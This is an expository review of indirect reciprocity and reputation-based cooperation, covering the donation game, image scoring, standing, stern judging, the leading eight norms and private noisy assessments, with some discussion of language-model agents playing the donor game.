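# Indirect reciprocity and reputation-based cooperation among AI agents

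## The donation game and the idea of helping by reputation

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they have treated others. Where enough people do this, a good reputation brings help from strangers, and cooperation can survive in groups too large for everyone to know each other. Biologists and game theorists have studied the idea since the late 1970s, mostly to explain human cooperation. More recently, computer scientists have started looking for it in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision.

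Most of this work is based on the donation game (also called the donor game), in which a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If c = 1 and b = 5, helping leaves the donor 1 point poorer and the recipient 5 points richer, a net gain of 4, while refusing changes neither score. A donor who cares only about their own points and faces no later consequences therefore does better to refuse, whoever the recipient is.

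If 100 players each act as donor ten times and recipient ten times, and everyone helps, each player finishes with 50 − 10 = 40 points. If one player always refuses while the other 99 help unconditionally, the refuser finishes with 50, and the others finish with 50 fewer points in total than if everyone had helped. Every player has the same reason to refuse, but if they all do, each finishes with zero instead of 40.

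According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the donation game became the standard test because it removes repayment between partners and isolates how a third party revises its opinion of a donor after seeing a single act.

### Direct, upstream and downstream reciprocity

Direct reciprocity is helping someone because they have helped you or may help you later. Robert Trivers set out the idea in 1971, and around 1980 Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made one version of it famous. This strategy, called Tit for Tat, helps at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity can last only if the same two players are likely enough to meet again. The chance that they do, w, must be greater than c/b, which is one in five with the numbers above.

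The term "indirect reciprocity" comes from the biologist Richard Alexander. In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) defined it as reciprocity in which the return comes from someone other than the person who received the help. Trivers had already called something similar "generalized reciprocity", but Alexander avoided that label because the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had used it for one-way giving, such as a mother nursing her child. Alexander also argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, and that apparent self-sacrifice is usually an investment in being seen as a good partner.

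Alexander sketched two patterns that researchers have since distinguished. In the first, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. This is upstream reciprocity, or "paying it forward", because B helps after being helped. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, gives the example of holding a door open for the next person after someone has held it for you. In the second pattern, downstream reciprocity, A helps B, and C, who was watching, later helps A because of what A did to somebody else. Only downstream reciprocity needs reputations, because B can pay a favour forward without knowing anything about C.

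Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled upstream reciprocity in 1989 and found it hard to sustain. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* (Masuda, 2011) describes their model. In it, n players form a ring, and each can help only the next player along. Each keeps helping as long as the player behind keeps helping them. After every step the game continues with probability w. A player who stops helping saves the cost c at once, but stops receiving help only when the break in the chain has travelled all the way round the ring, which takes n − 1 steps. The game may well have ended by then, so helping beats stopping only if w raised to the power n − 1 is greater than c/b.

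With two players, this is the condition for direct reciprocity. When c/b = 0.2, the continuation probability must be at least about 0.45 in a ring of three, 0.84 in a ring of ten, and 0.98 in a ring of a hundred. Masuda extended the model to general networks because the many triangles in real social networks might sustain paying it forward, but found that they help very little.

People still pay favours forward in experiments, though perhaps not for long. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* found that such cooperation fades. Participants in groups of 17 or 19 played both a pay-it-forward game and a reputation game, which differed only in what players learned before choosing. In the pay-it-forward game, they learned how their upstream neighbour had just treated them, and in the reputation game, how their downstream neighbour had just treated someone else.

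The downstream pattern has been more influential. Alexander's version had a further step, in which A goes on to help C. Sigmund points out that this step makes watching others only a preliminary to direct reciprocity, because C uses what it saw to pick a partner and the two then trade favours. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), by Martin Nowak and Sigmund, dropped the last step. In their models, cooperation can still benefit the cooperator even if the same two players never meet again. Since then, "indirect reciprocity" on its own has usually meant the downstream kind, as it does here.

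### Acting, watching, judging

In downstream reciprocity, a donor helps or refuses to help someone, and others who see or hear about it revise their opinion of the donor. When the donor later needs help, whoever is in a position to give it helps or refuses according to that opinion. Others observe and judge that choice too, so everyone in the group is, in Alexander's phrase, "continually being assessed and reassessed".

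The whole incentive to help comes from the last step. Refusing to help doesn't lower a player's payoff if nobody sees the refusal or if nobody acts on the resulting bad reputation.

The loop depends on two rules. Observers use the assessment norm to mark a donor good or bad after seeing the donor help or refuse. Donors use the action rule to decide whether to help, given the recipient's reputation. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, use "social norm" for the two together, which is common in the field and often causes confusion.

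"Help the good, refuse the bad" is an action rule, but it is easily confused with an assessment norm, which determines how observers judge those who help or refuse. Suppose A refuses to help B, who has a bad reputation, while two observers watch. One marks A as bad for refusing. The other keeps A's reputation good because refusing a bad recipient is justified. Both observers may follow the same action rule and would refuse B themselves, but the next time A needs help, only the second gives it. An experimenter who finds that agents favour recipients with good reputations has therefore learned something about their action rule but little about their assessment norm.

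*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) puts this in compact notation. The recipient's reputation X is either good or bad, and the donor's action A is either to cooperate (help) or to defect (refuse). The action rule S(X) gives the donor's action, and the assessment rule R(X, A) gives the probability that an observer marks the donor good. If each probability is either 0 or 1, the four combinations of X and A allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assessment norms, but there are only four action rules. Some of the 16 norms ignore X and need only first-order information, which is what the donor did. The rest also need second-order information, which is the recipient's reputation or past conduct.

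Reputations can be public, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of each individual, or private, meaning that observers keep their own opinions, which can differ. A central authority that did all the judging would make reputations public, and Schmid and colleagues note that much of the classic theory assumes something like this. In their model, each member of the population sees a given act only with some probability, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. Two observers who share a norm can therefore disagree about a donor, and this can lead them to disagree about everyone who deals with that donor.

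Writers on AI agents sometimes distinguish reputation from trust differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, uses "reputation" for an agent's public, verifiable record and "trust" for the private threshold someone sets before handing the agent a task.

### What it takes for helping to last

Theorists test a norm by asking whether anyone would gain by abandoning it. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few who do something else earn less, so their strategy does not spread.

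A simple case from Sigmund shows the reasoning. Everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused somebody before, and a donor knows this with probability q. Players who follow the rule gain 5 as recipient and pay 1 as donor, 4 in all. A lone player who always refuses pays nothing and receives help only from donors who don't know, which comes to 5 × (1 − q). The refuser earns less whenever q is greater than c/b, here 0.2. If donors know the recipient's record half the time, refusing brings in 2.5 against 4. (The rule also has a serious weakness, which concerns how observers should treat someone who refuses a refuser.)

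In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the equilibria of a version of the game meant for AI agents. Players alternate between donor and recipient, no pair meets twice, and each player values a point in the next round at γ points now, where γ is at most 1. Three of their results matter for interpreting the experiments.

If the game has a known last round, the only equilibrium (in the strict sense, where strategies must also make sense after every possible history) is for everyone to refuse in every round. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reputation worth protecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no end but only the donor and recipient ever learn what the donor did, the only equilibrium is again for everyone to refuse. But if the game has no end and everyone sees every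 act, an equilibrium with helping exists as long as γ is at least c/b. A donor who gives up 1 point now keeps a good reputation and receives 5 points in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if those 5 points are worth at least 1 point today. The same result holds when the others learn of the act only through gossip, that is, messages from the recipient to players who did not see it.

Universal refusal is also an equilibrium in these last two cases. A society of helpers is mathematically possible, but a given set of agents may not end up in one.

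Zhu and colleagues object that *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an earlier study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), used a game of finite length, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. This is true of the game's rules, but Vallinder and Hughes withheld the number of rounds from their agents to stop them reasoning backwards from the last one. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on whether the question is about the rules or about what the players know.

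### A language model as donor

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. In these experiments, an "agent" is usually just a language model playing the game through a prompt. The experimenter writes the rules and some information about the recipient into the prompt, and reads the model's donation from its reply.

Vallinder and Hughes printed their prompts in full. In the general instructions, they tell players that everyone starts with 10 units of a resource, that in each round a donor gives up some amount and a randomly paired recipient gets twice that amount, and that the goal is to have as many units as possible after the final round. Before play, each agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy. Each time it is the donor, it gets a new prompt with that strategy, the round number, both players' current holdings and a short history.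 In the sample prompt, the recipient gave 60% of its resources in the last round to a second player. That player had given 50% to a third player in the round before, and the third player had given 50% in the round before that. The agent reasons briefly and then states how many units it will give.

This differs from the textbook game in a few ways. The donation is an amount instead of a yes or no, and each unit given is worth two to the recipient, so b/c is 2 instead of 5. More importantly, Vallinder and Hughes give the model a raw record of conduct, including some second-order information, and leave the model to interpret it instead of programming in a reputation. If the agent has an assessment norm, the researcher has to infer it from the donations and the text the model writes.

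### Why agents would meet as strangers

Reputation would matter much less if AI agents mostly dealt with the same few partners, as some probably will, because direct reciprocity could then sustain cooperation. But there are reasons to expect many one-off transactions. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes agents that hire other agents for specialised jobs, buy access to data or computing power, and handle money for their owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that such transactions will be frequent and numerous, and mentions AgentDNS, a system built to let agents automatically find and call on other organisations' agents. An agent that can search a directory for each new task has no particular reason to return to its last supplier, and the two owners may never have heard of each other.

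Some of the same conditions also make reputation harder to rely on. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that agents may be pseudonymous, temporary or spread across legal jurisdictions, and lists reputation, identity and law among the supports that then fall short. Sigmund quotes David Haig: "For direct reciprocity, you need a face; for indirect reciprocity, you need a name." An agent that can take a new name can discard the record attached to its old one.

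### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models and simulations are one of several sources of evidence. They can show which norms keep cooperation stable under stated assumptions, but not that anyone follows those norms. Sigmund, who built many of the models, calls them artificial devices that are useful for thought experiments but far from reality.

Experiments with people fill part of that gap. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the first well-known one, in which Swiss students using pseudonyms decided whether to give one another money after seeing the recipient's earlier choices. Because the experimenter controls what each donor sees, such studies can isolate the effect of reputation on human helping. Researchers need to test separately whether machines respond in the same way.

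Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, typically begin with no knowledge of human customs. They are useful for testing whether a norm can arise from payoffs alone, though the designer chooses those payoffs. Language models, by contrast, have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, quite possibly including papers on this game. Experiments on them measure how the kind of system people deploy behaves under a given prompt. However, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a model may have seen one game far more often than another in training, so its behaviour in the donor game may not carry over to other social dilemmas.

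Other evidence comes from reputation systems already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that gives agents a registered identity and stores feedback about them, which each reader can turn into a reputation. Unlike in a laboratory game, nobody controls the conditions. An agent with good ratings may win work because of the ratings or because it charges less, and the ratings themselves may be fake. A field experiment can address the first problem by varying only reputation. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created member profiles on a website where people do each other services for free. The profiles differed only in their history of serving others, and each sent out requests for services. Members were more likely to agree to requests from profiles with a history of helping.

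## Theory with shared reputations

The simplest kind of reputation is a running count of what someone has done. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps, and falls by one when the player refuses, no matter who the recipient is. Everyone knows everyone else's score. This way of judging became known as image scoring.

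A player's strategy is a single number, k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. With k = 0, a player helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. A very low k amounts to helping everybody, and a k above the highest possible score amounts to helping nobody.

In the first simulation, 100 players began with random values of k. Each generation consisted of 125 random pairings, so a player had 2.5 interactions on average and almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. A player who helped lost 0.1 points, and the recipient gained 1. At the end of each generation, players left offspring in proportion to their points. After 150 generations nearly everyone had k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

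### Why q times b must exceed c

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simpler version by hand. A player's score is good if they helped the last time they were a donor, and bad if they refused. "Discriminators" help unless they know the recipient's score is bad, and "defectors" never help. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability q.

If everyone else is a discriminator and lives are long, a player does better by helping when q > c/b, or q × b > c, as in the earlier example. Here q × b is the average benefit a player loses by having a bad score each time it needs help. Nowak and Sigmund point out that the condition resembles Hamilton's rule, the biological principle that helping a relative can evolve if the degree of relatedness is greater than c/b, with acquaintance in place of relatedness.

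Short lives make the condition stricter, because defectors start with a clean record and receive full help until they first refuse someone. If each round is followed by another with probability w, and a player is the donor in half of the rounds, a defector spends a fraction w/(2 − w) of all rounds with a bad score. The loss from defecting is multiplied by that fraction, so the condition becomes q × b × w/(2 − w) > c. Equivalently, players must play more than (qb + c)/(qb − c) rounds on average, which is about 2.3 rounds when b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5.

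A high q, the probability that a player knows another's score, is harder to achieve in large groups. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act, and only they and the recipient updated the donor's score. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100.

### Why image scoring fails

When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced discriminators, and then defectors returned.

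The middle step happens because discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically when there is nobody to refuse. They earn the same, so chance alone determines how many there are of each. Defectors can invade once discriminators fall below a share of c(2 − w)/(qbw). With b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.9, this threshold is 24% of the population if donors know every score (q = 1) and 49% if they know only half of them (q = 0.5). Unconditional kindness therefore does harm in the long run. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* also makes the point that helping everyone benefits free riders.

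A more basic problem is that image scoring gives donors no reason to discriminate. Observers consider only whether a donor helped, so a donor who refuses a defector gets a bad score, and one who helps a defector gains as much reputation as from helping anyone else. If a good score is worth more than c, the donor should help everyone. If it is worth less, the donor should help no one. But if nobody discriminates, a good score is worth nothing.

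Mistakes make things worse. Suppose everyone discriminates, everyone knows every score, and one donor refuses by accident. That donor gets a bad score, so the next donor to meet them also refuses, as the strategy requires, and gets a bad score too. The player who made the mistake can regain a good score by helping somebody, but by then they will, on average, have passed on one bad score. Each bad score therefore leads to another on average, and new accidents add more, so good scores slowly disappear. If 1% of attempts to help fail, and everyone starts out good, about half the population is bad after each player has been a donor 69 times.

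*A tale of two defectors* (2003), by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once the model includes errors. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein had already criticised image scoring in 2001. They used a more complex population structure and found that an older rule, standing, was better at establishing cooperation, according to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*.

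These results assume that individuals meet at random. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, instead let donors give to anyone in their group, or to nobody. Image scoring then led to almost maximal cooperation. Donors could avoid defectors without damaging their own scores, because they could help someone else instead.

### Standing and justified refusal

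The economist Robert Sugden described standing in 1986, twelve years before image scoring. Everyone begins in good standing, and anyone who fails to help someone in good standing loses it. Refusing to help someone who has lost their standing is called justified refusal and does not harm the donor's own standing, so donors can withhold help from defectors and still receive help themselves.

Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing, unlike image scoring, is evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. But standing requires observers to distinguish a donor who refuses out of selfishness from one who refuses because of what the recipient did. Panchanathan and Boyd describe this as needing information about intent. In the models, observers make this distinction using the recipient's reputation, which is second-order information.

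In Sugden's version, a justified refusal leaves the donor's standing as it was. Simple standing instead marks the donor good, so observers don't need to know the donor's previous reputation. The table compares simple standing with image scoring and two other norms. Each row lists four numbers, where 1 means observers mark the donor good and 0 means bad.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
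|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The norms differ only on how to treat people with bad reputations. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan all start with good reputations. Ana refuses to help Ben. Cara then refuses to help Ana, but Dan helps Ana.

Ana becomes bad under all four norms because she refused to help Ben, who was good. Ben stays good, since being refused does not affect his reputation. Cara stays good under simple standing and stern judging, where refusing someone bad is justified, but becomes bad under image scoring and shunning. Dan stays good under image scoring and simple standing, where helping is always good. Under stern judging and shunning he becomes bad, because he helped Ana when she was bad. Being helped does not restore Ana's reputation, but she can recover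 under any of the norms by helping someone good.

Image scoring and shunning differ only in how they judge someone who helps a person with a bad reputation, as Dan did. The same is true of simple standing and stern judging. If everyone helps the good and refuses the bad, nobody gives such help, so the two norms in each pair produce exactly the same reputations.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared the norms in a simulated population where such players exist. Each of 100 players always helped, always refused, or helped only the good, and tended to copy others who earned more. Everyone shared the same opinions, b/c was 5, and both kinds of error (failing to help and misjudging a donor) happened 1% of the time. The share of interactions in which the donor helped was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple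 standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. (The methods section of Pires and colleagues misprints stern judging with shunning's four numbers, but defines it correctly in words.)

The gap between stern judging and simple standing must come from how observers judge players like Dan, who help everyone. Under simple standing, these unconditional helpers keep their good reputations and lose only c each time they help a bad recipient. This seldom happens while most people are good, so unconditional helpers can still become more common by drift, which can let defectors spread. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient also loses them their good reputation, and others may then refuse to help them.

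### Second-order free riders

Social scientists call someone a second-order free rider if they benefit from living in a group where people refuse to cooperate with defectors, but leave the refusing to others. The same problem arises in theories where people punish cheats at a loss to themselves. Someone who cooperates but never punishes avoids that loss, so the punishers may die out.

Indirect reciprocity has an advantage here because refusing to help saves c. With b = 5 and c = 1, Cara finishes one point ahead of Dan under simple standing, and both keep their good reputations. Under image scoring, Cara saves the point but may lose five points when she next needs help.

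In 2004, Panchanathan and Boyd applied this idea to collective projects in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. People in their model first decide whether to contribute to a project that benefits the whole group, and afterwards help one another individually. Contributors withhold help from those who did not contribute. This requires little sacrifice, so the threat is easier to keep up than a punishment that requires more.

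*Second-order free-riding problem solved?* objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project and accept help afterwards but never give any. Adding them to a simplified version of the model made cooperation unravel. The paper defines a second-order free rider as someone who takes aid without giving it, so the term describes a different person from Dan. Donors have a reason to exclude such players if the assessment norm also marks people bad for refusing to help good recipients, as all four norms in the table do. But the dispute shows that a claim of stability applies only to the strategies included in the model.

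### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa addressed that concern in 2004 and 2006 by checking every strategy in a class that allowed third-order norms, in which an observer considers the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each has two possible values, making 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. A norm marks the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment norms. Action rules may depend on both players' reputations, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 rules.

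Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, searched all 4,096 combinations of 256 assessment rules and 16 action rules for those that kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable. They tested stability only against rare players who use a different action rule, because reputations are public and a few players who judge differently don't affect them.

Eight combinations passed. Murase and Hilbe (2023) derived the same eight mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*. The next table, following their paper, shows what the eight have in common.

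| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | What the donor should do | Donor's new reputation after helping | Donor's new reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Either | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the norm | Either | Either |

Five of the eight assessments are fixed. The other three can each be good or bad, which gives eight norms. Each norm has one matching action rule. When two bad players meet, the donor should help only if helping would earn a good reputation and refusing would not.

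A simplified version of Murase and Hilbe's payoff calculations shows why those five are fixed. Suppose almost everyone has a good reputation. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average they are the recipient once between two turns as donor. A good reputation is therefore worth b until the player's next decision.

Helping a good recipient costs c, so it must lead to a better reputation than refusing, or donors would refuse. If it does, both good and bad donors gain b − c by helping. Bad donors also need this rule to regain a good reputation after a mistake, a process Murase and Hilbe call apology and forgiveness.

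When the recipient is bad, a good donor must refuse, because otherwise a bad reputation would have no consequences. The donor must also stay good after refusing, or bad reputations would spread as they do under image scoring. Observers can label helping a bad recipient either good or bad, because the donor can already keep a good reputation by refusing, without losing any payoff. Two bad players hardly ever meet, so how observers judge those meetings has almost no effect on payoffs.

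Image scoring and shunning are not among the leading eight because they mark a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient. Only two of the leading eight, simple standing and stern judging, are second-order norms. Because they ignore the donor's previous reputation, they must mark any donor good for refusing a bad recipient. They differ only in that helping a bad recipient is good under simple standing and bad under stern judging.

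### What the leading eight leave out

Murase and Hilbe found another 16 stable cooperative norms, the "secondary sixteen", which require b > 2c, whereas the leading eight require only b > c. Under the secondary sixteen, players with bad reputations are supposed to refuse to help good recipients, and regain a good reputation by doing so. A good player who wrongly refuses someone therefore loses b once but saves c twice, on the wrongful refusal and on the refusal that restores their reputation.

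These 24 norms are the complete list if judgments are always either good or bad and only the donor's reputation can change. Murase and Hilbe also allowed the recipient's reputation to change, which gives 524,800 distinct norms, of which 2,944 are stable and cooperative. Some of these do not include justified refusal. In one group, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, and the recipient becomes good. The donor still refuses, because helping would also make the donor bad and would reduce the donor's payoff by c. Justified refusal is therefore essential in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, but not in every reputation system.

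Allowing recipients' reputations to change can also help a group recover from mistakes. But Murase and Hilbe found that norms that correct errors quickly need a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to be stable.

Their results apply when errors are very rare, so that nearly everyone is good nearly all the time. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) drops this assumption. It calculates the long-term benefit of gaining a good reputation and uses that value to test stability in populations where bad reputations and refusals are common.

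*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to groups. Each player either contributes one unit to a common pool or keeps it, and the total is multiplied and divided equally. The main analysis, which uses groups of three, identified 128 norms that keep cooperation high and remain stable even when the pool multiplies contributions by only 1.1. Under all of them, players should contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player should withhold if exactly one of the others is bad. Withholding only when everyone else is bad would let a lone defector live off the group.

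In the two-player game, reputations always recover in the long run, even if almost everyone starts out bad, but this is not guaranteed in groups. Under 12 of the 128 norms, a population that starts with too few good members can end up with almost everyone bad, although the same norm would have sustained cooperation if more members had started out good.

### Simple norms do as well as complex ones

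The leading eight pass the same test but don't all perform equally well. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated competition between norms in 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with one of the 256 third-order norms. Within a tribe, people copied the action rules of those who earned more. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and richer tribes were more likely to win. The losing tribe adopted parts of the winner's norm, and a few of the winner's members replaced some of the loser's.

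Pacheco and colleagues ran this 500 times for each value of b, and stern judging emerged as the norm. It ignores the donor's previous reputation, although third-order norms, which take it into account, were also available. The result did not depend on how the tribes fought. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that stern judging succeeds because every encounter has one good choice and one bad one. Anyone can also regain a good reputation with a single act.

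This supports stern judging only if groups with different norms compete and the losers adopt the winners' norms. The model also assumes that everyone in a tribe already shares its norm, and Pacheco and colleagues do not try to explain how individuals acquire it.

*Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) studies fourth-order norms, which also take into account the recipient's previous reputation. There are 65,536 of these norms. The paper measures a norm's complexity by counting the conditions in the shortest logical statement of when a donor is good. Image scoring has one condition ("the donor helped"). Simple standing has two ("the donor helped, or the recipient is bad"). Stern judging has four ("the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad"). The most complex norm has 32.

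For each norm, Santos and colleagues simulated 50 players who copied successful strategies and sometimes made mistakes, with b = 5 and c = 1. Cooperation was above 90% under stern judging, and no more complex norm did noticeably better. Only about 0.2% of the fourth-order norms and about 2% of the third-order norms passed 90%.

Simple standing did not keep its high level of cooperation once players could use the extra information. Only four of the leading eight, those that label a good donor bad for helping a bad recipient, fit the pattern that Santos and colleagues found among the successful fourth-order norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found that either label was possible in this case and two others.

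The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Ohtsuki and Iwasa asked whether a few players with a different action rule would earn less than everyone else in a very large population. Under simple standing, unconditional helpers earn only slightly less. Santos and colleagues measured how much cooperation a small population achieves over a long time, with new strategies arising by chance. Under those conditions, a slight disadvantage may not keep unconditional helpers rare, so a norm that is stable in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's analysis can still lose much of its cooperation.

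In both sets of simulations, one witness judges each act and the whole population adopts that judgment. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that this would make no sense if people followed different norms, because players have to trust judgments made by others. Stern judging depends heavily on judgments being shared. Pires and colleagues found that a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation when players formed their own opinions.

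## Theory with private opinions, errors and gossip

When opinions are private, followers of the same norm can disagree about somebody. The harm this causes depends largely on whether the norm takes the recipient's reputation into account.

### How one mistaken opinion spreads

Suppose everyone in a group uses stern judging, sees every act and starts with a good reputation. Ben helps somebody, but Ana mistakes this for a refusal. Ana now thinks Ben is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good.

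Cara then helps Ben. Most people mark her good for helping a good recipient, but Ana marks her bad for helping a bad one. If Cara had refused, Ana would have marked her good and the others would have marked her bad. Either way, Ana and the others disagree about Cara, and they will then disagree about the next person who helps or refuses her. When Ana is the donor and meets Ben, she refuses to help him. She thinks this is justified, but everyone else marks her bad, so they will also disagree about whoever deals with Ana.

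Disagreements can also disappear. If Ben next helps Eva, whom everyone considers good, Ana marks him good again. Without further mistakes, two observers using stern judging disagree about a donor after the donor acts exactly when they already disagreed about the recipient, so on average the number of disagreements stays the same.

New mistakes increase disagreement between observers. Let d be the share of the group about whom two observers disagree, and e the chance that exactly one of them misreads an act. They will disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient or if exactly one of them misread the act, but not both, because the two differences cancel out. The chance of disagreement is therefore d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e, which equals d only when d is one half. However rare mistakes are, the two observers eventually disagree about half the group, as if they had judged everyone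 by tossing coins. If each misreads 1% of acts, they disagree about roughly 43% of the group once everyone has been a donor 50 times.

Under image scoring, the recipient's reputation doesn't affect how observers judge a donor. Two observers disagree about a donor only if one of them misread the donor's latest act, which happens about 2% of the time at the same error rate, and they usually agree again after the donor's next act. Ana's mistake still does some harm, because she refuses Ben and gets a bad score for it, but everyone, including Ana, agrees on that score.

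Simple standing lies in between. Under this rule, helping always counts as good, so people who disagree about a recipient still agree about anyone who helps that recipient. Disagreement spreads only through refusals, which are rare while most people have good reputations.

### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all of the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), reprints the study with its proofs.

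In the model, each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. In every round, a donor and a recipient are picked at random. Both observe what the donor did, and each of the other players does so with probability q. Each observer independently misreads the act with the same small probability, then applies their norm using their own opinions of the donor and recipient.

Hilbe and colleagues first simulated 90 players with fixed strategies. A third followed one of the leading eight, a third always helped, and a third always refused. Each player saw 90% of the others' interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. A second set of simulations used b = 5 and c = 1 and let 50 players switch between the same three strategies. Players tended to copy those who earned more.

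In the table, the first two columns of verdicts show how observers judge the donor in two of the three situations where the leading eight differ. The next two show how often followers of the norm considered each other good and how often they considered players who always refuse good. The last shows how common the norm was in the long run when players could switch.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Followers seen as good | Defectors seen as good | Long-run share |
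|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L4 | Good | Good | 87% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | 65% | 42% | Under 1% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

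Followers of stern judging could not tell each other from defectors, as the coin-tossing calculation predicts. Followers of L8 came to see everyone as bad and never helped anyone, so their 50% share brought no cooperation.

How well followers think of each other depends largely on how their norm judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, the donor becomes bad, so one mistaken opinion of a recipient leads to mistaken opinions of anyone who helps that recipient. Schmid gives exact results for how a group of followers recovers from a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. In a group of 50, recovery under L1 or L3 takes between 49 and 57 rounds on average, about one turn as donor for each player. Under stern judging it takes about 175 rounds, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the group never recovers. In that case, one player ends up considering all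 the others bad, and they all consider that player bad.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which replaces good and bad with a continuous scale, also finds that how fast a group recovers depends mainly on how it judges people who help the bad. Condemning them when reputations are public keeps unconditional helpers from spreading and so protects the group against defectors. But when opinions are private, the group also condemns people who helped because they thought the recipient was good.

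The second verdict determines whether defectors can win a good reputation. Under L3 to L6, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help a bad recipient. Defectors do this whenever they meet each other, which happens more often as their numbers grow. Once defectors had taken over, followers of these four norms almost never spread again.

L1 and L7 avoid that problem, but unconditional helpers could replace their followers, and defectors could then replace the helpers. Only L2 was common most of the time. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, because L2 players often had mistaken opinions of one another. In a population of only L2 players who saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%.

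*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki, 2023) showed that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable with private opinions, while stern judging cannot. This later result is consistent with simple standing's poor showing, because stability concerns only populations that already follow the norm. Hilbe and colleagues also found a few combinations of benefit and error rate at which simple standing resisted both unconditional helpers and defectors. But their long-run shares also depend on whether the norm can return after defectors have taken over, and simple standing is very bad at that.

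### Repairs that leave opinions private

In direct reciprocity, a version of Tit for Tat that sometimes helps after a refusal can restore cooperation between two players who would otherwise keep retaliating after a mistake. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two similar changes to the leading eight norms. In one, observers sometimes mark a donor good when the norm calls for a bad mark. This reduced cooperation under every norm, because it creates new disagreements when one observer forgives a donor and another does not. In the other, donors sometimes help a recipient they consider bad. This occasionally raised cooperation slightly, but the norms still failed to spread.

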